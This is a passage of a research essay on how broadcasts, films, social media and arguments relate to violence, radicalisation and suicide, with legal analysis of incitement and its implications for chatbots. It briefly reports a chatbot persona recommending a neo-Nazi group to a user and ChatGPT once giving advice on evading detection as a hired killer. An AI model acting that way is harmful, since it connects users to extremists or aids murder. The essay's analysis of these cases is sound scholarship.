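Straus does think the radio had some effect. The tribunal's judgment lists about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places and attacks followed, nearly all in or around the capital. Perpetrators who said the radio had incited them were also more likely to have led the killing, and they tended to commit more violence. They may already have been the most extreme before they tuned in, but Straus thinks it plausible that RTLM encouraged a few hardliners and showed everyone else who was in charge.

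These results conflict with Yanagizawa-Drott's less than they seem to. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, the other 90% of participants would have taken part without it, and most participants could truthfully say that the radio wasn't their reason. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM could say the same, so interviews are likely to miss this indirect effect, which was the largest part of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for militias. Straus repeated his conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's paper.

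### Is the figure of 10% right?

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) questions whether radio reception is a good measure of listening. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but on Yanagizawa-Drott's map only about 20% of people had reception. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to the fields and listening in bars. Rwandans often farmed on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

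If villages without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison between villages becomes less clear. Random errors would usually make an effect harder to detect, so they can't easily explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found one. Danning's objection is stronger if the errors follow a pattern. For example, a government resettlement programme moved many families to hillsides or valley floors, and its choice of sites may have depended on the same terrain that affected the predicted signal.

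Danning also tested whether reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this for 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the RTLM data and 64.5% of the time without it.

This result should reduce confidence in the 10% figure, but it doesn't refute it. A typical difference in reception changed prosecutions by only 12 or 13%, and many other things affected how violent a village was, so a real effect of that size might hardly improve the predictions. Danning worked for FIRE, the free-speech organisation, which has an interest in showing that hate speech doesn't cause violence. But he used Yanagizawa-Drott's data, and anyone can repeat the test.

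In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people needed to start the killing. Straus had earlier found no good match between RTLM's range and where violence began first, but he didn't know the range and had to try four possible ranges.

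There is therefore reasonable evidence that RTLM helped the genocide start sooner in some places and directed particular attacks in the capital. Whether it increased the total number of killers is still disputed. If the 10% figure is right, and if deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions (an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative), RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths. During the genocide, the commander of the UN peacekeepers asked other countries to jam the station, but none did. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming it would cost about $4 million.

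### Nazi radio and its listeners' earlier beliefs

German radio in the 1930s is a different kind of natural experiment because its political content reversed. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler took control of the radio when he became chancellor in January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

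Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. They found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it, and increased the vote once Hitler did. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to determine who could listen, so they also relied on distance from transmitters, which makes it more likely that the districts differed in other ways. But if the districts with stronger signals had simply been friendlier to the Nazis, they should have leaned towards them in both periods.

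| Election | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The 1930 result offers some support for both arguing back and restriction. The government broadcast criticism of extremists while denying them airtime, so it is impossible to tell how much each policy contributed.

Voting for a violent party differs from taking part in violence. For the years after the Nazis had consolidated power, Adena and colleagues looked at deportations of Jews to concentration camps before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, places with better radio reception had more of both.

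The effect depended on local history. It was strongest in places where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier, or had voted heavily for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a sizeable Jewish community but no history of antisemitism, Nazi radio reduced deportations and letters. Listeners there may have learned what the regime was like and become less willing to help it.

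Propaganda can increase violence without changing anyone's mind, by showing people who already hate a group that nobody will punish them for attacking it. Adena and colleagues point out that this effect can't explain why denunciations fell in some places. At least some listeners must have changed their views, in one direction or the other. The study compares places rather than people, so it can't show which listeners the broadcasts persuaded and which they repelled.

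Danning cites a similar finding from the United States, where broadband access increased racial hate crimes only in areas with higher levels of racism.

### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrays black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. The Klan, a white-supremacist group, had disbanded decades earlier. About 10 million Americans saw the film in its first two years, roughly a fifth of the adult white population. Few theatres could house the projection equipment and orchestra it needed, so distributors took it from town to town for nearly five years.

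Ang's paper *The Birth of a Nation* uses the film's slow tour as a natural experiment. He worked out where and when the film was showing from newspaper advertisements, as he describes in EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023). Counties were four times more likely to have a lynching in the month after the film arrived, and race riots also increased sharply. A general rise in racial violence across the country should not have produced jumps timed to the film's arrival in each county. In state figures, murders of minorities rose but murders of white people did not. *Mickey*, a popular comedy from 1918, had no such effect, so the violence was probably not just the result of drawing a crowd to the cinema.

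The film also helped to revive the Klan, which re-formed six months after the premiere and had more than 4 million members by 1924. Distributors may have shown the film in places where the Klan would have done well anyway, so Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, before the film existed, with counties that didn't. He estimates that a screening made a county over 60 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter.

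Counties with theatres might also have been richer or better connected, which could have helped the Klan to recruit. But in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, having an early theatre did not predict a later Klan chapter. This is good evidence that the film mattered, although Kansas is only one state. The 60-point figure applies only to counties that showed the film because they had a theatre, and it may be different elsewhere.

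The new Klan wore white robes and burned crosses, as the Klansmen in the film did. The original Klan had done neither, so some members were evidently copying the film. Ang also suggests that screenings helped sympathisers find one another, which they had to do to form lynch mobs and Klan chapters. Unlike Nazi radio, the film increased support in many kinds of places, not only the most racist.

Violent entertainment doesn't always increase violence. Ang cites research that found assaults fell on the day modern violent films were released, because people who might have committed assaults were at the cinema.

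### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz did a similar study of social media, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021). It covers more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017, ranging from assaults to arson. They tracked online hostility to refugees by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party. They estimated how many people in each municipality used Facebook partly from the followers of a Nutella page, because liking Nutella reveals little about a person's politics.

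Something about social media probably contributed to anti-refugee violence. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people used Facebook, and this link largely disappeared when Facebook or the local internet had a major outage. If the same news had prompted both the posts and the attacks, and heavy Facebook users had lived in more hostile places, the link would probably have persisted during outages, because people could still get the news from newspapers and television.

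The study doesn't show that any particular attacker had read the posts. Facebook may have persuaded people, or it may have helped already hostile people organise. The outages may also have delayed some attacks rather than preventing them.

### Imitation after reports of suicide

All these cases involved hostility between groups. Researchers have also studied whether the media can lead someone to a fatal act without an enemy or a movement, by looking at reporting on suicide. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined these studies in a 2020 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*. They found that suicides rose by about 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the month or two after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

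An increase of 13% means about 130 additional suicides for every 1,000 that would normally have occurred in that period. Nearly everyone who reads such a report is unharmed, but the audience is so large that an effect on a few susceptible people shows up in national statistics. Part of the increase could reflect grief for the celebrity, which would have spread even if the reports had been more careful.

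Reports about people who survived a crisis may have the opposite effect. In a 2010 study of nearly 500 Austrian press reports, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whose friends talk him out of killing himself. The study showed only a correlation, but later randomised trials found that stories of recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people.

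This is a reason for a chatbot to leave out the method when a user asks about a celebrity's suicide, and to mention that people recover from suicidal crises. It is weaker evidence about how the argument for human extinction affects readers, because that argument is a general claim about existence and gives them no person to imitate.

### From a mass audience to one reader

RTLM reached people during a civil war, and Hitler took over German radio during a depression. Both could also tell their listeners that the state was on their side. Hutu who listened to RTLM learned that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and might treat them as traitors if they refused to join in. This was true, and it mattered even to Hutu who didn't hate Tutsi, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. *The Birth of a Nation* had less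 official support, but it quoted President Woodrow Wilson, who had it shown at the White House.

A chatbot that explains RTLM's doctrine to a student may tell him that the station called for murder, but it gives him no reason to think the police will ignore a murder.

Mass media also help people to coordinate. A man may be willing to join a mob only if he expects his neighbours to join too, and when a broadcast is popular, he can assume that they have heard it. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, militia violence rose sharply only once the radio signal covered a large part of a village, although the estimates are imprecise. A user doesn't learn what his neighbours think from a private conversation with an AI system. But if he asks it for a recruiting leaflet and hands out 500 copies, he can create a shared message, so the historical cases are more relevant to the leaflet than to an explanation given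 in private.

Repetition may matter too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. RTLM had been broadcasting for nine months when the genocide began, while many people must have seen *The Birth of a Nation* only once. A chatbot could repeat a message as often as RTLM did if a user kept coming back to it.

The German finding about earlier beliefs probably applies to private reading as well. A passionate defence of a violent doctrine might encourage a sympathetic user even if it would disgust the average reader. The cases of mass violence reveal little about a person planning to attack alone, because he needs neither a mob nor the government's permission. The suicide studies are closer to his situation, since they concern people who act alone after seeing something in the media. But those people are copying an example of suicide, and he would have to be willing to kill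 someone else.

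## Why most people who hold extreme ideas never act on them

Far more people approve of political violence than commit it. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and the United Kingdom said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds take part in jihadist violence. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

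That figure is rough because it rests on broad poll questions. The share who act could be far higher than 1% among people who feel a personal duty to use violence.

Most people find it hard to hurt anyone, which is one reason so few act on extreme ideas. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) cites research showing that soldiers often struggle to fire at the enemy even when their own lives depend on it. Thoughts are also poor predictors of extreme acts in general. In research that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, as many as 91% of college students reported homicidal thoughts, and hardly any of them will kill anyone. The gap between thought and act is narrower for suicide, with about 45% of students reporting suicidal thoughts and 5% attempting it at some point.

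### Three accounts of the path to violence

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared radicalisation to climbing a staircase that narrows towards the top. People on the ground floor see their situation as unjust. On the floors above, they look for ways to improve it, grow angry at those they blame, come to see terrorism as right, join a terrorist group, and finally learn to see enemy civilians as less than human. In his model people must climb the floors in that order, which predicts that nobody joins a terrorist group before accepting terrorism.

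The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, however, describes militants who joined through relatives or friends and developed a radical ideology only afterwards. In a 2015 review of research on Western jihadists, Hafez and Mullins also argue that case histories don't show an orderly progression. The staircase may describe some recruits well, but not all recruits follow its fixed order.

McCauley and Moskalenko use two pyramids instead, one for opinion and one for action. Each has fewer people at each higher level.

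| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Attacks civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels, and can be high on one pyramid but low on the other. A man might join an armed group because his brother belongs to it, and pick up its doctrine later. Humam al-Balawi spent months writing fierce jihadist posts online but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why only a few radicals act.

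Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) tested parts of this model in *Measuring Political Mobilization*. They asked American and Ukrainian students, and a representative panel of Americans, how ready they were to take legal action for a cause and how ready they were to take illegal or violent action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinct, and the results gave only mixed support to the popular idea that activism leads to violence. The questions measured only stated intentions, which people don't always act on.

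A 2021 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which covers 127 studies from democratic countries, is a better test of how closely opinion and action are linked. Radical attitudes had a correlation of 0.48 with violent intentions and 0.30 with radical behaviour. Attitudes and behaviour are therefore only loosely connected, with attitudes accounting for about 9% of the variance in behaviour.

In *Psychological Factors in Radicalization*, Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain radicalisation by needs, narratives and networks. The main need is for significance, the desire "to matter, to be someone, to have respect". Someone who has been humiliated may feel this need strongly. A narrative then presents violence for a cause as a way to earn respect, and a network of people who believe the narrative reinforces it. With different friends, the same person might have sought respect without violence,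 for example by joining the fire brigade. The model predicts that violence is most likely when all three factors are present.

Evidence that psychological needs play a role in extremism is weak. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2025) combined 75 samples with 30,082 people and found no significant overall link between the two, although the results depended on how researchers measured the need. In Wolfowicz and colleagues' review, the quest for personal significance correlated at only 0.14 with radical attitudes and 0.11 with violent intentions.

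Having friends who support or engage in deviant behaviour, including radicalism, correlated more strongly with radical behaviour (0.30) than with radical attitudes (0.17). Online contact with other radicals also correlated with radical behaviour (0.31). Radicals may seek out people like themselves, which probably explains part of this link.

These figures don't show whether the three factors combine as Kruglanski expects. The 84 studies in *The significance quest theory and the 3N model* are hard to compare because they measured needs, narratives and networks in very different ways. McCauley and Moskalenko also object that the need for significance is too general a concept. They find it hard to distinguish from an older theory that people become aggressive when they have less status than they think they deserve.

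If networks matter this much, a chatbot that puts a user in touch with extremists may do more harm than one that explains their beliefs. For example, the Julius Evola persona recommended a neo-Nazi group to Allen.

### Does ideology cause violence?

Researchers disagree about how much a terrorist's doctrine has to do with his violence. He may kill because he believes it, or he may have other motives and use it as an excuse. Doctrine could also determine whom he attacks, or help people with different motives work together.

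Sceptics point to people's reasons for joining militant groups. In ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, McCauley says that many join for status, power, comradeship, revenge or escape from their problems. The Rwandan perpetrators who told Straus that officials and neighbours had recruited them also fit this view.

Some terrorists seem to know little about the doctrine they kill for. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslim radicals who had not turned to violence. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have gone to university and taken part in political protests. If studying radical doctrine deeply led people to violence, we would expect the terrorists to have the deeper understanding.

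The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers interviewed 20 of the radicals but profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports, which may reveal less about what someone knows. Someone with shallow knowledge can also have an ideological motive, as does a man who knows one line of scripture and takes it as an order to kill.

However, some historians think ideology drives even very large atrocities. Daniel Goldhagen argued that widespread support among ordinary Germans for eliminating the Jews was a sufficient motive for the Holocaust. Mass killings also often damage the regimes that commit them, which is hard to explain by self-interest and so points to ideology. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it very weak when Germany invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya communities drove many Maya to join the guerrillas it was fighting.

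Leader Maynard thinks both sides wrongly assume that ideology matters only if the killers are true believers, and then argue about how many there are. In his view, most perpetrators are somewhere between devotion and indifference. Some half believe the official justification, some want a promotion, and some go along because everyone around them does. An ideology can still influence someone who doesn't believe it, because it determines what his superiors and neighbours pressure him to do.

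Leader Maynard's example is the Ottoman Empire's genocide of Armenians during the First World War. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians didn't, and the government had less extreme ways to protect itself. Other European empires had similar fears about their minorities and didn't try to annihilate them. He concludes that the difference lay in what Ottoman leaders believed about Armenians and about security. The comparison is useful, but it can't isolate the effect of ideology because the empires also differed in other ways.

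He also thinks mass killing depends more on extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security than on the utopian plans to remake society that many scholars focus on. Supporters of mass killing say that a group of civilians is a threat, has committed serious crimes and doesn't belong to the community. They add that killing these people is a soldierly duty, that it will bring great benefits, and that there is no alternative. Mugesera's 1992 speech, with its claim that Tutsi wanted to exterminate the Hutu, follows this pattern closely.

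If Leader Maynard is right, the sceptics can be correct about why people join and still underestimate the effect of doctrine. A man who wants excitement or revenge may have no particular victim in mind until a doctrine gives him one. However, Leader Maynard's evidence comes from campaigns by governments and armed groups, so it may not apply to people who attack alone and have no superiors to obey.

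Evidence about individuals also suggests that beliefs about violence matter. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, compared 103 extremists in Europe and North America who had been involved in terrorist violence with 103 who had not. The most important risk factors were access to weapons and alignment with a group or movement that used only violence. Extremists were less likely to become involved in violence if they had good self-control, were raising children, or belonged to a group that used nonviolent methods as well as violent ones.

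People who already want to fight may choose the most violent movements, so a movement's strategy may not be the cause of their violence. But the result gives a chatbot some reason to challenge the claim that only violence will work, even if it doesn't challenge the user's other political views.

### Which traits go with radical views and behaviour

Wolfowicz and colleagues' review ranked about 100 factors by their correlation with radical attitudes and 33 by their correlation with radical behaviour. A negative correlation means people with the trait tended to be less radical.

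| | Radical attitudes | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Among the largest | Feeling a duty to obey the law (−0.55) | Previous imprisonment (0.63) |
| | Dehumanising other people (0.43) | Being male (0.39) |
| | Exaggerated masculinity (0.42) | Recent job loss (0.37) |
| | Low attachment to life (0.41) | Criminal record (0.35) |
| Among the smallest | Depression (0.00) | Religious upbringing (0.01) |
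| | Being a student (0.00) | Religious conversion (0.01) |
| | Being an immigrant (0.01) | Being married (−0.03) |

Several popular explanations of terrorism fit the data poorly. Radical attitudes barely correlated with income and social status (−0.04) or religiosity (0.05). Factors that predict ordinary crime had much stronger correlations. Low self-control, for example, had a correlation of 0.25 with radical attitudes and 0.28 with radical behaviour.

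Some of the largest figures are also among the least certain. The figures for previous imprisonment and dehumanisation each come from two estimates, and the one for dehumanisation covers only 394 people and has a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.72. Some studies of behaviour compared terrorists with the general population, while others compared them with non-violent radicals.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Prison might put a man in touch with recruiters, or he might have gone to prison because he was already violent.

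Police and social workers use lists of such factors to judge whether someone is at risk. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that most of these tools weight every factor equally, which can lead them to flag many harmless people. Chatbots have the further problem that a conversation can reveal a user's interest in a doctrine but usually doesn't reveal whether he has been to prison or has just lost his job.

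### Mental illness and crisis among lone attackers

The evidence doesn't suggest that terrorists in general are mentally ill, though people often assume this about attackers who act alone. In *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) reviewed studies of 73 samples of terrorists, with 13,648 people in total, and found that 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population.

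The true rate may be higher, because many of the studies relied on press and court reports, which can leave out a diagnosis that seemed irrelevant to the case. Sarma and colleagues rated every study as having a high risk of bias. They found a rate of 27.8% when they counted any psychological problem, but only if it began before the person became involved in terrorism or before that involvement was detected.

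Rates of mental illness seem to be higher among people who attack alone. In one European sample, 37% showed some indication of mental illness and 25% had a clinical diagnosis. But the share with a diagnosis is no higher than the estimate for the general population, so a diagnosis does little to identify a future attacker.

McCauley and Moskalenko suggest there may be two types of lone attacker. Some, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", are isolated people with a grievance, experience with weapons and often depression. They resemble school shooters and assassins, and may have little to lose. Others are socially connected and feel unusually strong sympathy for people they see as victims. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to illegal action after holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter.

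Waagner's case suggests that a personal crisis can turn a long-held opinion into action, and the figures on employment are consistent with this. In Wolfowicz and colleagues' review, recent job loss correlated with radical behaviour at 0.37, about twice the 0.19 for unemployment in general. But the figure for job loss comes from only two estimates and is not specific to lone attackers. Millions of people lose a job or a relative every year and harm nobody.

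If a user tells a chatbot that he has just lost his job and his marriage, then asks it to defend a violent doctrine, the chatbot may do better to spend more of its reply on his losses than on the doctrine.

### Why an accurate test would still flag mostly harmless people

An AI company would have difficulty avoiding the problem by identifying the few dangerous users and answering everyone else freely, because the base rate of future attackers (their share of all users) is low.

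Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million of them will carry out an attack. The company has a test that correctly flags 99% of future attackers and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, and the test is probably far better than any real one.)

| | Future attackers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999,999 |
| Cleared | 1 | 98,999,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |

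The test flags about a million people, 99 of whom are future attackers, so a flagged user has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one. Before the flag, the chance was one in a million. A flag multiplies the odds by 99 because future attackers are 99 times more likely than other users to be flagged (0.99 ÷ 0.01), but the odds start so low that they are still very low afterward.

Testing for extreme beliefs would work even less well. If 5% of a company's 100 million users thought political violence was justified, and all 100 future attackers were among them, a perfect test for that belief would flag five million people. Only 1 in 50,000 of them would be a future attacker.

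A second test of the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 1 in 100 for someone who failed both, but only if the tests made unrelated mistakes. They probably wouldn't, since a novelist writing in the voice of a bomber could easily fail both.

The same test would be right much more often about suicide, because suicide is much more common than terrorism. If one in 200 users were going to attempt suicide, roughly one in three of the people the test flagged would be among them. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to mention a crisis line to a user who seems suicidal than to treat a user with extreme opinions as a terrorist.

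### What a company can do with a flag

A 1 in 10,000 chance that a user will act on an extreme idea can justify a response that takes very little away from a harmless user, such as a historian. The chatbot could answer in a calmer tone, ask why the user is interested, or explain a doctrine without writing a stirring speech for it.

It could also justify having a trained person read some of the conversations. At ten minutes each, reading a million conversations would take about 83 people a full year, and nearly all the users whose private conversations they read would be harmless. A company would do better to narrow the list first.

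A flag like this doesn't justify closing someone's account or reporting them to the police, since the company would be wrong about 9,999 times out of 10,000. It is also a poor reason to refuse to explain an idea. The company can't assume that the person asking is dangerous, so to justify refusing, it needs to show that the explanation itself does harm.

A user who states a plan to attack is much more likely to be an attacker than one flagged by the test. Suppose that half of future attackers tell the chatbot that they plan to attack a particular place, and that one in 100,000 other users says the same thing as a joke or in anger. Among 100 million users, 50 attackers and about 1,000 other people would say this. About 1 in 21 of them would be an attacker, a rate nearly 500 times higher than among users flagged by the test.

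This signal misses half of the attackers, while the test missed only 1%, but it is still far more informative because harmless users rarely trigger it. These figures are also invented, and the result depends heavily on how often people make threats they don't mean. If one user in 1,000 made such a threat, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

Research on terrorism gives some support to this approach. Schuurman and Carthy note that earlier studies linked a stated intent to cause harm with involvement in terrorism. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that treating extreme beliefs and extreme actions as the same thing makes prevention less accurate, and recommends looking for warning signs in behaviour. It describes the evidence for those signs as promising but not settled.

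Even at 1 in 21, most people who announce an attack would not carry one out, so a person should read the conversation before anyone calls the police. But ignoring a real threat could do so much harm that a quick review is clearly worthwhile, and the chatbot should refuse to help with the plan in the meantime.

*The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) suggests that efforts to turn people away from violent action may go better without trying to change their opinions. For example, a chatbot could tell a furious user that he may be right about his government, and still try to persuade him to put the gun away and call someone he trusts.

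## Where the law separates advocacy from incitement

Few people act on extreme ideas, so a law against spreading them would mostly punish speakers whose audiences did nothing. American courts now protect most of these speakers, and let the state punish advocacy of violence only when it amounts to incitement, which they define very narrowly. The Supreme Court took 50 years to settle on that rule, and British and international law draw the line elsewhere.

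### From "clear and present danger" to imminent lawless action

During the First World War, Charles Schenck and other Philadelphia socialists mailed leaflets to drafted men. The leaflets compared conscription to slavery but recommended only peaceful steps, such as petitioning for repeal of the draft. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld Schenck's conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress could punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of a harm it is entitled to prevent, in this case obstruction of the draft. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that any reader had refused to serve. Despite this strict-sounding test, a week later the Court upheld a ten-year sentence for the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who had made an anti-war speech.

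In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction for belonging to a group that advocated violence. She had helped to organise a communist party, but had supported a failed resolution to seek power through elections. Justice Louis Brandeis voted with the majority because she had not raised the right argument in the lower courts, but his concurrence proposed a much stricter test for punishing speech. The harm had to be serious, and so imminent that it might happen before people had time to discuss the speaker's claims. If they did have time, the state should rely on "more speech, not enforced silence".

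The Court moved away from Brandeis's view during the Cold War. Eleven leaders of the American Communist Party had organised classes on books by Marx, Lenin and Stalin, and prosecutors charged them with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court upheld their convictions. The main opinion adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which judges consider whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction. As an inequality, a restriction is justified if p × G > C, where p is the probability of the harm, G is how bad it would be and C is how much the restriction curtails free speech.

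This formula can justify suppressing almost any speech if G is large enough. If a revolution would kill a million people, a one in 1,000 chance of revolution amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A government could likewise silence a philosopher who defends human extinction, because even a one in a billion chance that the argument leads to extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths. Judges also have no reliable way to estimate such probabilities. Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent that the books were legal and sat on library shelves, so the crime depended on who taught them.

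*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) replaced this approach. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally where hooded men, some armed, burned a cross. He said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. The Court unanimously threw out his conviction and overruled *Whitney*. A state can now punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to produce it. Prosecutors must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood, however grave the harm, so the test protects the philosopher.

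The Court applied the imminence requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), when it overturned the conviction of an anti-war protester who had said, as police cleared a road, that the crowd would take the street later. The Court reasoned that at worst he was advocating lawbreaking at some indefinite time, and that he hadn't addressed anyone in particular.

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) was harder because violence had followed the speech. Black residents of a Mississippi county were boycotting white-owned shops, and the civil rights leader Charles Evers reportedly warned that their own people would break the necks of anyone who ignored the boycott. Shots were later fired at the homes of some who did. But the violence came weeks or months after the speech, and the Court held that the First Amendment protected what Evers said. The shopkeepers were suing for damages, so the case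 also matters for lawsuits against AI companies, because it shows that free speech can defeat a civil claim as well as a prosecution.

The imminence rule works best for a speaker in front of a crowd. A man who reads a manifesto at home may act on it a year later, so *Brandenburg* is more likely to protect a patient recruiter than someone who urges a crowd to violence on the spot. Brandeis would reply that the year gives other people time to change the reader's mind, but they can't do that if they don't know what he is reading.

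### Aid to listed groups and the speaker's state of mind

*Brandenburg* doesn't cover all speech connected with violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American organisation wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes peacefully. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could make this training a crime, because it might free up the party's resources for violence and make the party look more respectable.

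The Court stressed that people could still praise the party independently. The crime is knowingly providing a service to a listed group or working under its direction. A chatbot that explains the party's ideology to a student clearly does neither. A company that knowingly let the party use its chatbot to draft petitions might well have committed the crime.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, including some that implied he was watching her or told her to die. The Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat of violence. The standard for incitement is stricter, and prosecutors must show that the speaker intended to cause disorder. The Court explained that incitement is close to passionate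 political protest, and a looser standard would frighten protesters into silence.

### The "Hit Man" manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered a disabled eight-year-old boy, the boy's mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry in order to get the boy's trust fund. Perry had never killed anyone before. According to McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill*, Perry followed at least 20 instructions from the book *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders.

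To get an early ruling on the free-speech question, Paladin took the unusual risk of conceding that it had intended criminals to use *Hit Man* to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that the book had assisted Perry. It argued that the First Amendment still protected it because the book did not incite anyone to commit an imminent crime. The trial judge agreed, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court reversed his decision and allowed the case to go to trial.

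The appeals court started from the rule that helping someone commit a murder is unlawful, even if the help consists only of words. *Brandenburg* protects people who argue in the abstract that others should break the law. *Hit Man* gave detailed technical guidance on how to do it, so the court saw no reason to require imminence. This makes sense, because the case for requiring imminence is that listeners have time to hear a reply when the harm is not imminent, and a reply does not make working instructions less useful.

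Paladin's admission of intent was also important, because the court did not want to make publishers liable just for knowing that some reader might misuse a chemistry textbook or a crime novel. But it thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent even without the admission, because the book had little use except murder, the company's marketing seemed aimed at would-be killers, and the text encouraged readers to go through with it. The judges expected that news reports, films and novels would almost never support such an inference.

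Paladin settled in 1999 before a jury heard the case. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and the Supreme Court has never decided the point.

The ruling separates reasons from operational help, much as Scanlon did with his recipe for nerve gas. It is less useful against a company whose chatbot gives the same instructions, because a chatbot has many lawful uses and its developer usually tries to stop it from helping murderers. In April 2026, McHugh asked ChatGPT how a hired killer might avoid detection, and it gave her advice, but it refused when she tried again in July. The change makes it hard to argue that OpenAI wanted to help killers, but a claimant could use it to argue that the company should have acted sooner.

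### British offences

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, a person commits an offence by publishing a statement that a reasonable member of the public would understand as encouraging terrorism, if he intends to encourage it or is reckless about doing so. Praise for past attacks counts if readers would take it as a suggestion to copy them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that violence was imminent or likely, or that anyone felt encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Someone who quotes such a statement has a defence if he doesn't intend to encourage anyone and clearly doesn't endorse it.

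The Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to possess material likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online, even without a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. A reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence. The Court of Appeal held in *R v K* (2008) that the material must offer practical assistance, so a document that only encourages terrorism falls outside this offence.

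British law also distinguishes ideas from operational help, but it restricts both. A teenager who, out of curiosity, persuades a chatbot to give him bomb instructions could commit an offence by reading them.

### Strasbourg, Rabat and the Rwandan media case

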